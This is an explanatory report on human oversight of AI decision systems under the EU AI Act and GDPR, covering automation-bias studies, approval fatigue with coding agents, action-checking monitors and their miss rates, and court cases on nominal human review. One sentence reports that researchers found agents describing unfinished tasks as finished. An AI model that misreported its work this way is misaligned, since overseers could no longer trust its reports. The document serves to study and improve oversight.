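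The experiment is better known for another figure, that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors clinicians made with AI help. It is easy to misread this as the share of wrong AI outputs that clinicians accepted. In fact, the clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 AI-assisted readings, and in 132 of these a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong diagnosis. The breakdown of all 8,000 readings allows a more useful calculation:

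| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI judged correctly (about 91%) | 88% | 99% |
| Scans the AI judged wrongly (about 9%) | 77% | 67% |
| All scans | 87.2% | 96.4% |

When the AI was wrong, clinicians still reached the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time, compared with 77 per cent without it. The AI's wrong diagnoses therefore did some harm, but much less than the good its correct ones did. The figure of 132 may overstate the harm, because in about 64 other readings clinicians corrected their own earlier mistake although the AI was wrong. People evidently don't always judge the same scan the same way, so some of the 132 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

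The combination also beat the AI alone, which was right on about 91 per cent of the scans. Accuracy rose from 96.5 to 98.2 per cent among the 9 sports-medicine experts, and from 79.0 to 95.5 per cent among the 15 clinicians without sports-medicine training. The second group was clearly less accurate than the AI when working alone, so based on the average pattern in the meta-analysis, the combination should have done worse than the AI alone. It did better, probably because the clinicians and the AI tended to fail on different scans, so each could make up for the other's mistakes.

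Before the test, the researchers taught the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of wrong diagnoses and warned them not to rely on it completely. Afterwards they interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all denied that the AI had misled them. A questionnaire that asks overseers whether they rely too much on the system is therefore poor evidence for Article 14(4)(b).

No patient depended on these diagnoses, and clinicians using the AI spent an average of only 9.4 seconds on each scan. They might look longer if they had to explain the diagnosis to a patient, or less carefully if other patients were waiting.

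### Wrong suggestions from a trusted system

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists did far worse at categorizing mammograms when the category suggested to them was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, considers this experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. They believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

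Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and for only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent, and for very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for more than half of those mammograms.

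The experiment did not test what would have happened without the ten correct suggestions at the start, so their effect is unknown. But a new caseworker could easily start the same way in daily work. If 5 per cent of the aid system's proposals are wrong, there is a 60 per cent chance that her first ten are all correct. The city could make sure that she sees a few errors during training, before she gets used to a system that always seems right.

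### Skills after routine use of AI

An overseer who relies on a system every day may lose the skill to decide without it. Researchers have studied this mainly in colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination and the doctor decides which are real. Doctors measure their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

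*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the introduction and three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

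If the software caused the whole drop, the loss would be serious. In randomised trials, the same kind of software raised detection by about 8 points while it was on. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI over those months, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the difference. The later patients were somewhat younger and included more men, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

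A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. In 5,013 colonoscopies, they counted those in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations in the three phases. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate did not differ significantly from their initial rate.

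Both results may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a day when the aid system breaks down and caseworkers suddenly have to decide alone. The Norwegian result is closer to what the office could expect if it switched the system off for several months.

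The Norwegian trial's confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, so the trial doesn't prove that they keep their skills. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. Okumura and colleagues, a Japanese-led team, observed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not fall. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve through practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

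Evidence from other fields is just as mixed. In the studies that Trattner collects, school pupils with unrestricted AI help did better in mathematics practice and then worse without it, but a tutoring version that guided them in steps largely avoided the harm. Pilots lose skills they seldom practise, especially cognitive ones such as navigation. In a decision-making task, people benefited from AI while they had it and showed no loss afterwards. The aid office can't tell from these studies how quickly its caseworkers would lose practice. It could have each of them decide ten files a week without a proposal and compare the results over time. This would take each caseworker two hours a week if every file takes 12 minutes.

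### Do explanations and uncertainty displays help?

Designers have plenty of advice on how to improve oversight, but far fewer tests of that advice. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommend remedies without pooling evidence on whether the remedies work. Individual experiments do exist, including several on explanations.

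The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports an experiment that compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on medical images. A *local* explanation marks what influenced the AI in a particular image, while a *global* one describes how the AI reaches its conclusions in general. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8 per cent of cases with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were right in only 23.6 per cent of cases with local explanations and 26.1 per cent with global ones. Physicians with local explanations also tended to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

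If such an AI gave correct advice in 90 per cent of cases, physicians would be right about 86 per cent of the time with local explanations and 79 per cent with global ones. A company that measured only overall accuracy would choose local explanations, and could advertise them as an oversight measure even though they would leave physicians no better at catching the AI's mistakes.

A study of hospital clinicians in 13 US states more directly tested explanations, which regulators often recommend. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Jabbour and co-authors gave clinicians nine patient cases to test how a systematically biased AI affected their diagnoses and whether explanations could limit the damage. The biased AI made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not significantly offset this, according to an outside physician in MDedge's *Systemic Bias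 in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

Explanations have had some success at improving people's own decisions. In an experiment on choosing physical exercises, which Trattner cites, people made better choices themselves immediately after seeing *contrastive* explanations, which compare the AI's choice with an alternative instead of only justifying it. For example, the aid system could explain why it proposed a refusal rather than the 600 euros the caseworker might have expected. That might help her learn the aid rules, but the experiment did not test whether people notice more wrong proposals.

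Displays of uncertainty also have a mixed record. In the knee experiment, the screen showed how accurate the AI had been in earlier cases with a similar output, using colour to make this easy to grasp. Clinicians still did worse with the AI than without it in part of the range where it was unsure. The experiment had no group that used the AI without the display, so the display may have helped, but not enough.

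The researchers therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. In a simulation, this reduced the number of diagnoses in which clinicians were misled from 132 to about 77, a drop of 41.7 per cent. The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that clinicians would answer exactly as they did without AI, and because the researchers used the same readings to choose which diagnoses to hide and to calculate the benefit.

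*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) reports another simulation, in which hiding doubtful outputs improved the joint result when the human performed better than the AI, but showing everything worked better when the AI outperformed the human. In the aid office, the better choice may differ between groups of cases. If tests show that caseworkers judge seasonal income better than the system does, the company could leave out the proposal for families with seasonal income and keep it for everyone else.

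### First judgments, training, accountability and time

Asking people to decide before they see the output is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step in the interface that makes people think before they can accept a proposal. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias* mentions an experiment that evaluated such functions, but gives no effect size. Trattner describes a related experiment in which Liao and Sundar gave people a misleading AI assistant and either required them to verify its answers or let them do so voluntarily. Both versions reduced trust in the assistant, but this does not show whether people would catch more wrong outputs or merely reject more correct ones.

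The effect of training is just as uncertain. The clinicians in the knee experiment received good training and later corrected most of the AI's errors, but all of them received it, so its contribution is unknown. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew which system might lead them to discriminate and followed it anyway. This suggests telling people about a general weakness isn't enough. Practice with concrete errors seems more promising, though none of these experiments compared the two.

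Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA, but he did not test this in the mammography experiment. But the interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that professionals who feel accountable to their employer may put its interests first. In the aid office, that could mean closing files quickly.

Some indirect evidence supports a lower caseload. *Check the box!* (2023) examined people who preselected job applicants with AI support and found that how intensively they verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. It also reports first evidence that both organisational and technical design matter. These findings do not show that 12 minutes per file produces a particular detection rate.

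### What a designer can assume about detection rates

The medical experiments give these results for cases in which the AI was wrong:

| People and task | Right final decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| 40 clinicians, knee scans | about 67% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 45.5% |
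| Physicians with local explanations, medical images | 23.6% |
| Physicians with global explanations, medical images | 26.1% |

These percentages count correct final decisions, so detection rates may be somewhat higher. Even so, no row supports a company's assumption that its caseworkers would catch at least 80 per cent of wrong proposals.

These figures can't reliably predict how many wrong decisions the aid office would issue. With the knee clinicians' accuracy, caseworkers would leave 165 of the month's 500 wrong proposals uncorrected and wrongly change about 60 of the 9,500 correct ones. The office would then issue about 230 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if it approved every proposal. With the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy, it would issue about 2,330. The tasks also differ. Choosing a category for a mammogram is a fine judgement on which readers often disagree with the reference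 answer, whereas a caseworker can divide a yearly income by twelve and see that the figures don't match.

Whether people detect an error depends heavily on whether they could have solved the case alone. The knee clinicians would have judged 77 per cent of the AI's problem scans correctly without it. Caseworkers might do better than that when a misread payslip appears beside the calculated income, and much worse when the payslip isn't on the screen. The share of wrong outputs also varies. It was about 9 per cent in the knee experiment and 30 per cent in the main part of the mammography experiment. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of which contained at least one false alarm from the AI. People who encounter errors this frequently have more reason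 to stay suspicious than a caseworker who encounters one in every twenty files.

For the same reasons, an authority should not use the knee experiment's 67 per cent as a pass mark for aid offices. The figure comes from particular clinicians, scans and working conditions. It also does not measure how much harm the remaining third would do to families, such as leaving them unable to pay rent.

A designer can safely assume that some wrong proposals will get through, that experienced staff will probably miss fewer of them, and that caseworkers can't reliably report how much the system influences them. The aid office has to measure for itself how often wrong proposals get through. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) is a useful model for such a study. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, it compares the fairness of the AI's recommendations, the choices recruiters make after checking them,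 and the choices recruiters make when they skip them. Nobody assigned the jobs to these conditions, so differences between the jobs could distort the comparison. The aid office could avoid this by choosing at random which files caseworkers decide without a proposal, and experts could then re-examine both groups of files.

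## What changes when the system is an agent that takes many actions?

Most participants in these experiments judged one output at a time, such as a scan or a pair of applicants, but an AI agent produces a chain of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages, and notes that there is no agreed definition.

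Suppose the company turns the aid system into an agent. Besides proposing amounts, it now searches the population register, writes to families for missing documents, sets deadlines, sends reminders and closes incomplete files. On average it takes 20 actions per application.

### Which unit to oversee

The mother who works summers in a hotel applies again. The agent asks her for payslips for the past twelve months and gives her the usual two weeks to send them. She sends the three she has. The agent reminds her that nine are missing, marks the file incomplete when the deadline passes, and closes it the next morning. Every step follows an office rule, and a caseworker would probably have approved each one. But the mother worked for only three months, so the other nine payslips don't exist. Her family gets no aid, although nobody refused her application. If the agent closes 200 such files a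 month, the weekly reviewer may see fewer refusals than before.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a similar case in which an agent manages a professor's calendar. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of the people the agent turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice.

An overseer can examine such a chain in several units:

- **A single action.** She can check whether a letter has the right address, but she can't see where the letter will lead.
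- **A plan.** She sees the request for twelve payslips and the closure rule together before anything happens. She can't yet see how the family will reply.
- **A session.** She sees everything the agent did on one file, but usually after the harm.
- **A set of permissions.** She decides whether the agent may close files at all. This covers every family at once, without looking at any of them.

The forum post *Article 14 at runtime* argues for evidence on every action. Its example is an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each call looks acceptable, but together they can amount to data theft. Remy Wehrung objects that someone should first justify giving the agent all three permissions. The author answers that without a record of actions, only the deployer can vouch for that justification. The aid office needs both the justification and the record. It should have asked whether the agent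 needs to close files, and an inspector would need the action log to find the request for nine payslips that never existed.

### What approving every action costs

At 500 applications a day, the agent takes 10,000 actions. The caseworkers work a combined 60 hours a day, so they would have 21.6 seconds to check each action. Spending two minutes on each would take 333 hours a day, the work of 45 caseworkers.

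The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of actions. If the agent gets each of its 20 actions right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, about 18 per cent of applications (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain at least one mistake. For 95 per cent of applications to be free of mistakes, the agent would need to get about 99.74 per cent of its actions right.

The most detailed figures on how people handle approval requests are self-reported by Anthropic and concern Claude Code, the software-writing agent it sells. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code used to request approval by default for every file change and every command. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Like an override rate, this figure means little unless we know how many of the requests were dangerous.

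The same article reports a more informative experiment, for which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the software replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. That difference fits approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

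Anthropic's *auto mode*, a program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that the program allowed, so both together would have stopped 943. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the program blocked in this experiment, so the comparison lacks a false override rate.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. If the program blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for the change. It reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. Willison (2026) agrees in a weblog comment, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour.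 But he points out that the program still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

For a high-risk system, such a program could not replace the overseer, but it could decide which actions she needs to see.

In Anthropic's earlier study, which used data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of Claude Code's actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to actively monitoring them.

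That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with risk. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. In a separate sample of customers' own agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. An AI model made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

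Anthropic concludes that laws should not require people to approve every action and should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The arithmetic for the aid office supports the first point. The evidence for the second comes mainly from software development, where, as Anthropic concedes, users can easily test the result. Caseworkers can't check a closed file by running it, as developers can with code.

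### Four alternatives to approving everything

| Design | What to specify | What to log | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by risk level | Which actions may run without approval; all others need it | The level of each action, the rule that set it and the approver | Submit 100 actions of known risk and count the risky ones that run without approval |
| Approval of plans | The permitted steps, and the changes that require a new approval | The approved plan and every departure from it | Seed flawed plans and count the rejections; order a step outside the plan and see whether the software blocks it |
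| Limits on permissions and budgets | The data and tools the agent may use; the maximum number of letters, closures and euros | The use of each limit and every blocked attempt | Try to exceed each limit, including by splitting a task between two agents |
| Monitoring with interruption | What the overseer sees, what triggers an alert, and the longest permitted time to a halt | Alerts, interruptions and the actions already in effect | Start a faulty run on a copy of the system and count the actions completed before the halt |

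Sorting actions by risk level saves a lot of time. If 19 of the 20 actions only read data, calculate or send routine letters, caseworkers only have to approve one action per application, which gives them 7.2 minutes for each, as before. But a request for payslips would count as routine, and so might closing the application afterwards. The company should therefore classify actions by their consequences and count any series of steps that ends an application without aid as a refusal. A caseworker would then see the proposed closure with the whole correspondence.

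People seem to examine plans more critically than single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3 per cent of individual requests. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so these figures aren't detection rates. The aid office couldn't review 500 separate plans a day on top of its other work, but it could approve one standard plan for each type of case. A caseworker who knows the hotel trade would notice that the plan for seasonal workers requests winter payslips. If the mother replies that she has only three payslips, the plan no longer fits and the agent should return the file to a person. As with payments, the approval must also apply only to the exact plan.

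**Limits** are the easiest of the four to verify, because a program outside the agent can enforce them. If the agent may close at most 25 files a day, a bad rule can affect at most 25 families a day. Willison similarly wants to run coding agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. However, a limit doesn't prevent mistakes within it, and all 25 closures could be wrong.

How well an overseer can monitor an agent depends on how quickly the agent works. If it acts every five seconds and the overseer needs three minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the agent completes 36 more actions. These extra actions hardly matter if they are register searches. If they are letters, holding them in the outbox until 18:00 would give the overseer time to recall them.

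A sensible combination for the aid office would be to approve standard plans, leave every refusal to a caseworker, and remove the agent's permission to close files. The log should record effects directly from the letter and payment systems, because researchers have found agents that reported unfinished tasks as finished.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Standard plans and limits both require the office to make decisions before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper from September 2026, bases its account of oversight on such decisions. It argues that checking every action removes the reason for using an agent, while checking only overall patterns means discovering some harms too late. The paper also draws on research into supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning.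 As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder, so more of the work has to happen before the agent acts and after it has finished.

The person in charge therefore writes a *normative agenda*, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand over to a person. In the aid office, the purpose might be to establish each family's need. The agent may not contact an employer without consent. It should treat a missing document as a reason to ask more questions, and must hand over the file if a family says the document doesn't exist. After each period of work, the person in charge checks the agent's actions against the agenda and revises it, so she doesn't have to foresee everything at the start.

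The paper sets three design requirements for the software:

- **Articulability.** The software can represent the agenda as reasons with exceptions. A flat list of prohibitions would lose the difference between a family that ignores a letter and one that cannot supply a document.
- **Inspectability.** People can compare whole series of actions with the agenda. A million correct explanations that nobody has time to read would not meet this requirement.
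- **Modifiability.** A change to one consideration reaches the agent reliably and soon enough for the next inspection to show its effect.

The paper maps these requirements to Article 14(4). Inspectability corresponds to point (a), on understanding and monitoring the system. Articulability helps with point (c), on interpreting its output. Modifiability, together with safeguards that stop the agent or call in a person, supports points (d) and (e), on overriding and interrupting it.

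The mapping leaves out point (b), on automation bias, although someone who reads an agent's explanations every week could easily start accepting them out of habit. Point (d) also fits modifiability poorly. A revised agenda protects later families, but point (d) concerns a decision "in any particular situation". The mother's file would reach a person in time only if someone had already written a condition that covers it.

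The paper assumes that the deployer writes the agenda, so in the example this is the city's responsibility under Article 26. The company would still have to build an agent that can follow an agenda, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. The city is at fault if it writes a careless agenda, and the company has to answer for an agent that doesn't follow a good one. If both have done their work properly and a family still suffers harm, the person in charge owes the family an explanation even though she deserves no blame. The paper calls this *strict moral answerability* and leaves the question of compensation open. It also limits its account to cases with one natural person in charge and excludes institutions, which is a serious gap for the AI Act because a deployer such as the city is an institution.

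The strongest objection to these requirements is that they may create an illusion of control. An office could have a written agenda, weekly inspections and a history of revisions while the agent carries on as before. The paper acknowledges this danger and claims only that its requirements make the illusion easier to recognise. On its account, an agent follows a reason only if it would act differently when the reason changed, so a tester could run the same 100 files with and without the consideration about missing documents. If the agent treats every file the same way both times, that part of the agenda has no effect on how it handles those files. The tester would also have to plant some faulty series of actions to find out whether anybody inspects the results carefully.

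The paper reports no experiment of its own. It says present agents probably don't meet the three requirements, and it favors postponing high-risk uses over relaxing the requirements. It leaves open whether such uses would also violate Article 14, because that depends on the case.

### When linked agents count as one system

These duties apply only if the agent is a high-risk system. The company might try to avoid this classification by using one agent to read documents, another to write letters and a third to calculate amounts, so that none of them decides about aid alone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would prevent this. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an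 individual. This includes agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Having a person approve the result doesn't change the classification.

The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that the parts of such a system cannot use the exemptions in Article 6(3). Freshfields, another law firm, describes one narrow exception for separable components that do purely procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. An agent that books rooms for interviews could probably qualify for this exception, but the letter-writing agent could not, because its requests for documents determine which files close.

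The city might instead buy a general-purpose agent and use it for aid applications. Under the draft's general principles, such an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote those uses. If the agent was not high-risk and the city gives it a purpose that makes it so, the city can take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. It is less clear whether writing an agenda for an agent that is already high-risk could count as a "substantial modification" and also shift those obligations to the city. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

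As of early October 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published the final version of its classification guidelines. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* finds no formal timetable. Even the final text will not be binding, and it will cover only classification. The company can learn from it that its linked agents need human oversight as one system, but it will need the Commission's later guidelines on compliance to help it choose between approval of actions, plans or permissions.

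## How have other laws made human involvement checkable?

While the Commission prepares its guidelines, the company can learn from laws that have dealt with similar questions for longer. Data-protection law already requires courts and regulators to decide whether a person really took part in a decision. Rules for automated driving and medical devices go further and set time limits or test procedures for what people do.

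### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A city that let software refuse aid by itself would probably need a law authorising this. According to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, an unofficial copy of the text, Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but the UK has replaced it.

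Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so it is stricter in one respect than Article 14 of the AI Act. Suppose the aid office let proposals take effect after a delay unless an official vetoed them, and 200 of the day's 500 proposals took effect unread. The right of veto, which Baum and Laux compare to a switch and contrast with the gate of a required approval, might count as an oversight measure under Article 14. But under Article 22, the 200 families would have a strong argument that only software had decided their cases.

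The word "solely" also gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Wilson and colleagues point out that someone whose case falls outside Article 22 loses the protections that depend on it, and that most AI systems in use probably fall outside it. Regulators have therefore tried to exclude nominal reviewers. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, summarised its own early guidance and that of its EU counterparts in three points. Reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They must have real influence, including the "authority and competence" to go against the recommendation. They must also interpret the recommendation and consider all the input data and additional factors.

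An inspector can check a person's authority by reading the permissions and office rules, and their competence by reading training records or setting a practical test. It is harder to establish that the person weighed up a recommendation, because that happens in their head. Three disputes show what courts and regulators have accepted as evidence of it.

### A credit score that decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked what data SCHUFA held, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

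The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The evidence of such reliance came from the German court that referred the case, which said that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on this description. The Court did not collect its own data or set a percentage above which a score becomes a decision.

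The Court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not, because it lacks the information. This reasoning fits the aid office less well, because the city both uses the system and decides the applications. The city should be able to get an explanation from the company and give it to the family. A court might still apply the judgment if caseworkers followed nearly every proposed refusal, but the judgment does not settle whether it would apply.

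The office can calculate how often its caseworkers follow the system. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 refusals in a month and caseworkers grant aid in 20 of those cases, so they follow 98 per cent of the proposed refusals. This rate alone doesn't prove careless review. But if 5 per cent of the proposed refusals were wrong, the caseworkers corrected at most 20 of those 50, and at least 30 families were wrongly refused aid.

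### Reviewers who existed on paper

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated because it suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialised team in Kraków investigated such cases, and that two team members had to agree before it deactivated a driver. It did not claim that software was entitled to do this alone. A lower court had accepted Uber's explanation in 2021.

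The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not adequately explained its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken with the drivers to hear their side before the decision. The number of reviewers did not help Uber's case, because two people can also review a decision superficially.

The case was decided on missing evidence, so it does not prove that the Kraków team never read a file. It does show that an organisation relying on human review has to produce the evidence for that review. For a particular person's case, the organisation should be able to show who reviewed it, what that reviewer knew and why she agreed with the software. An organisation chart and a written procedure show only what should have happened. In the aid office, the oversight record for the hotel worker's case would contain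 most of these details. If the record held only a name and a click on "approve", the city would lack evidence much as Uber did.

### The fine of August 2026

In a second Uber case, the Dutch data-protection authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros on 17 August 2026. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, lists Articles 22 and 13 as the legal basis. Article 13 requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the case began with a complaint by 171 French drivers. The regulator found that Uber's systems blocked accounts when they detected suspected fraud or when a driver's ratings fell below a threshold, and that no human took part in the decision.

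Here the authority did not have to judge how carefully a reviewer had worked, which is much harder than proving that there was no reviewer. If an account is blocked because a number crosses a threshold, the software's rules and logs can show that no person was involved.

Even so, the facts are in dispute. Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*, a Greek news report, says Uber stated that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations across Europe in 2021. It told reporters that it had stopped the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and the rating-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Uber plans to appeal, so a court may still reach a different conclusion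 about what the software did.

### What the human must know, review and be able to change

The UK rewrote its rules on automated decisions after leaving the EU. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the new provisions into force on 5 February 2026, and they are now Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under these articles, a decision counts as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether it did must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

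The statute does not define "meaningful", although ministers may specify by regulation which cases count. The details are in a draft by the regulator, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. California put its list in the binding regulations under its consumer privacy law. The part on automated decisions covers businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, and they must comply with it from 1 January 2027. A technology is covered if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement, and the regulations define human involvement by three conditions.

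| | UK, draft guidance | California, regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, with suitable training and qualifications | Know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision |
| Review | Take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision | Review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision |
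| Change | Be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it | Have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis |
| Timing | Before the decision applies to the person | No separate condition in the definition |
| Record | Keep a record of how the human was involved | No separate condition in the definition |

Both lists are more useful to a tester than the word "meaningful". California's conditions don't apply to the aid office because it is not a business, but if they did, a tester could ask caseworkers to explain an output, check whether they open the payslip, and try out a change. Only the second condition remains difficult to test, because "analyse" requires more than opening a document, and California's definition sets no minimum time or detection rate.

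Under the UK draft, a person should apply the criteria every time the organisation makes a decision about someone. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in a decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a personnel manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement. In another, software evaluates by itself whether someone is entitled to a social security benefit and how much to pay, so there is no meaningful human involvement.

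Failing the test has different consequences in the EU and the UK. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK now permits most such decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. California also attaches duties to automated decisions, including notice before use and, with exceptions, a right to opt out.

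An organisation in any of these places can still avoid the extra duties by claiming that a human was involved. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support". Only 1 per cent of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024. In a separate survey of organisations that use AI, 84 per cent said they check its outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and Uber had also described its review as thorough.

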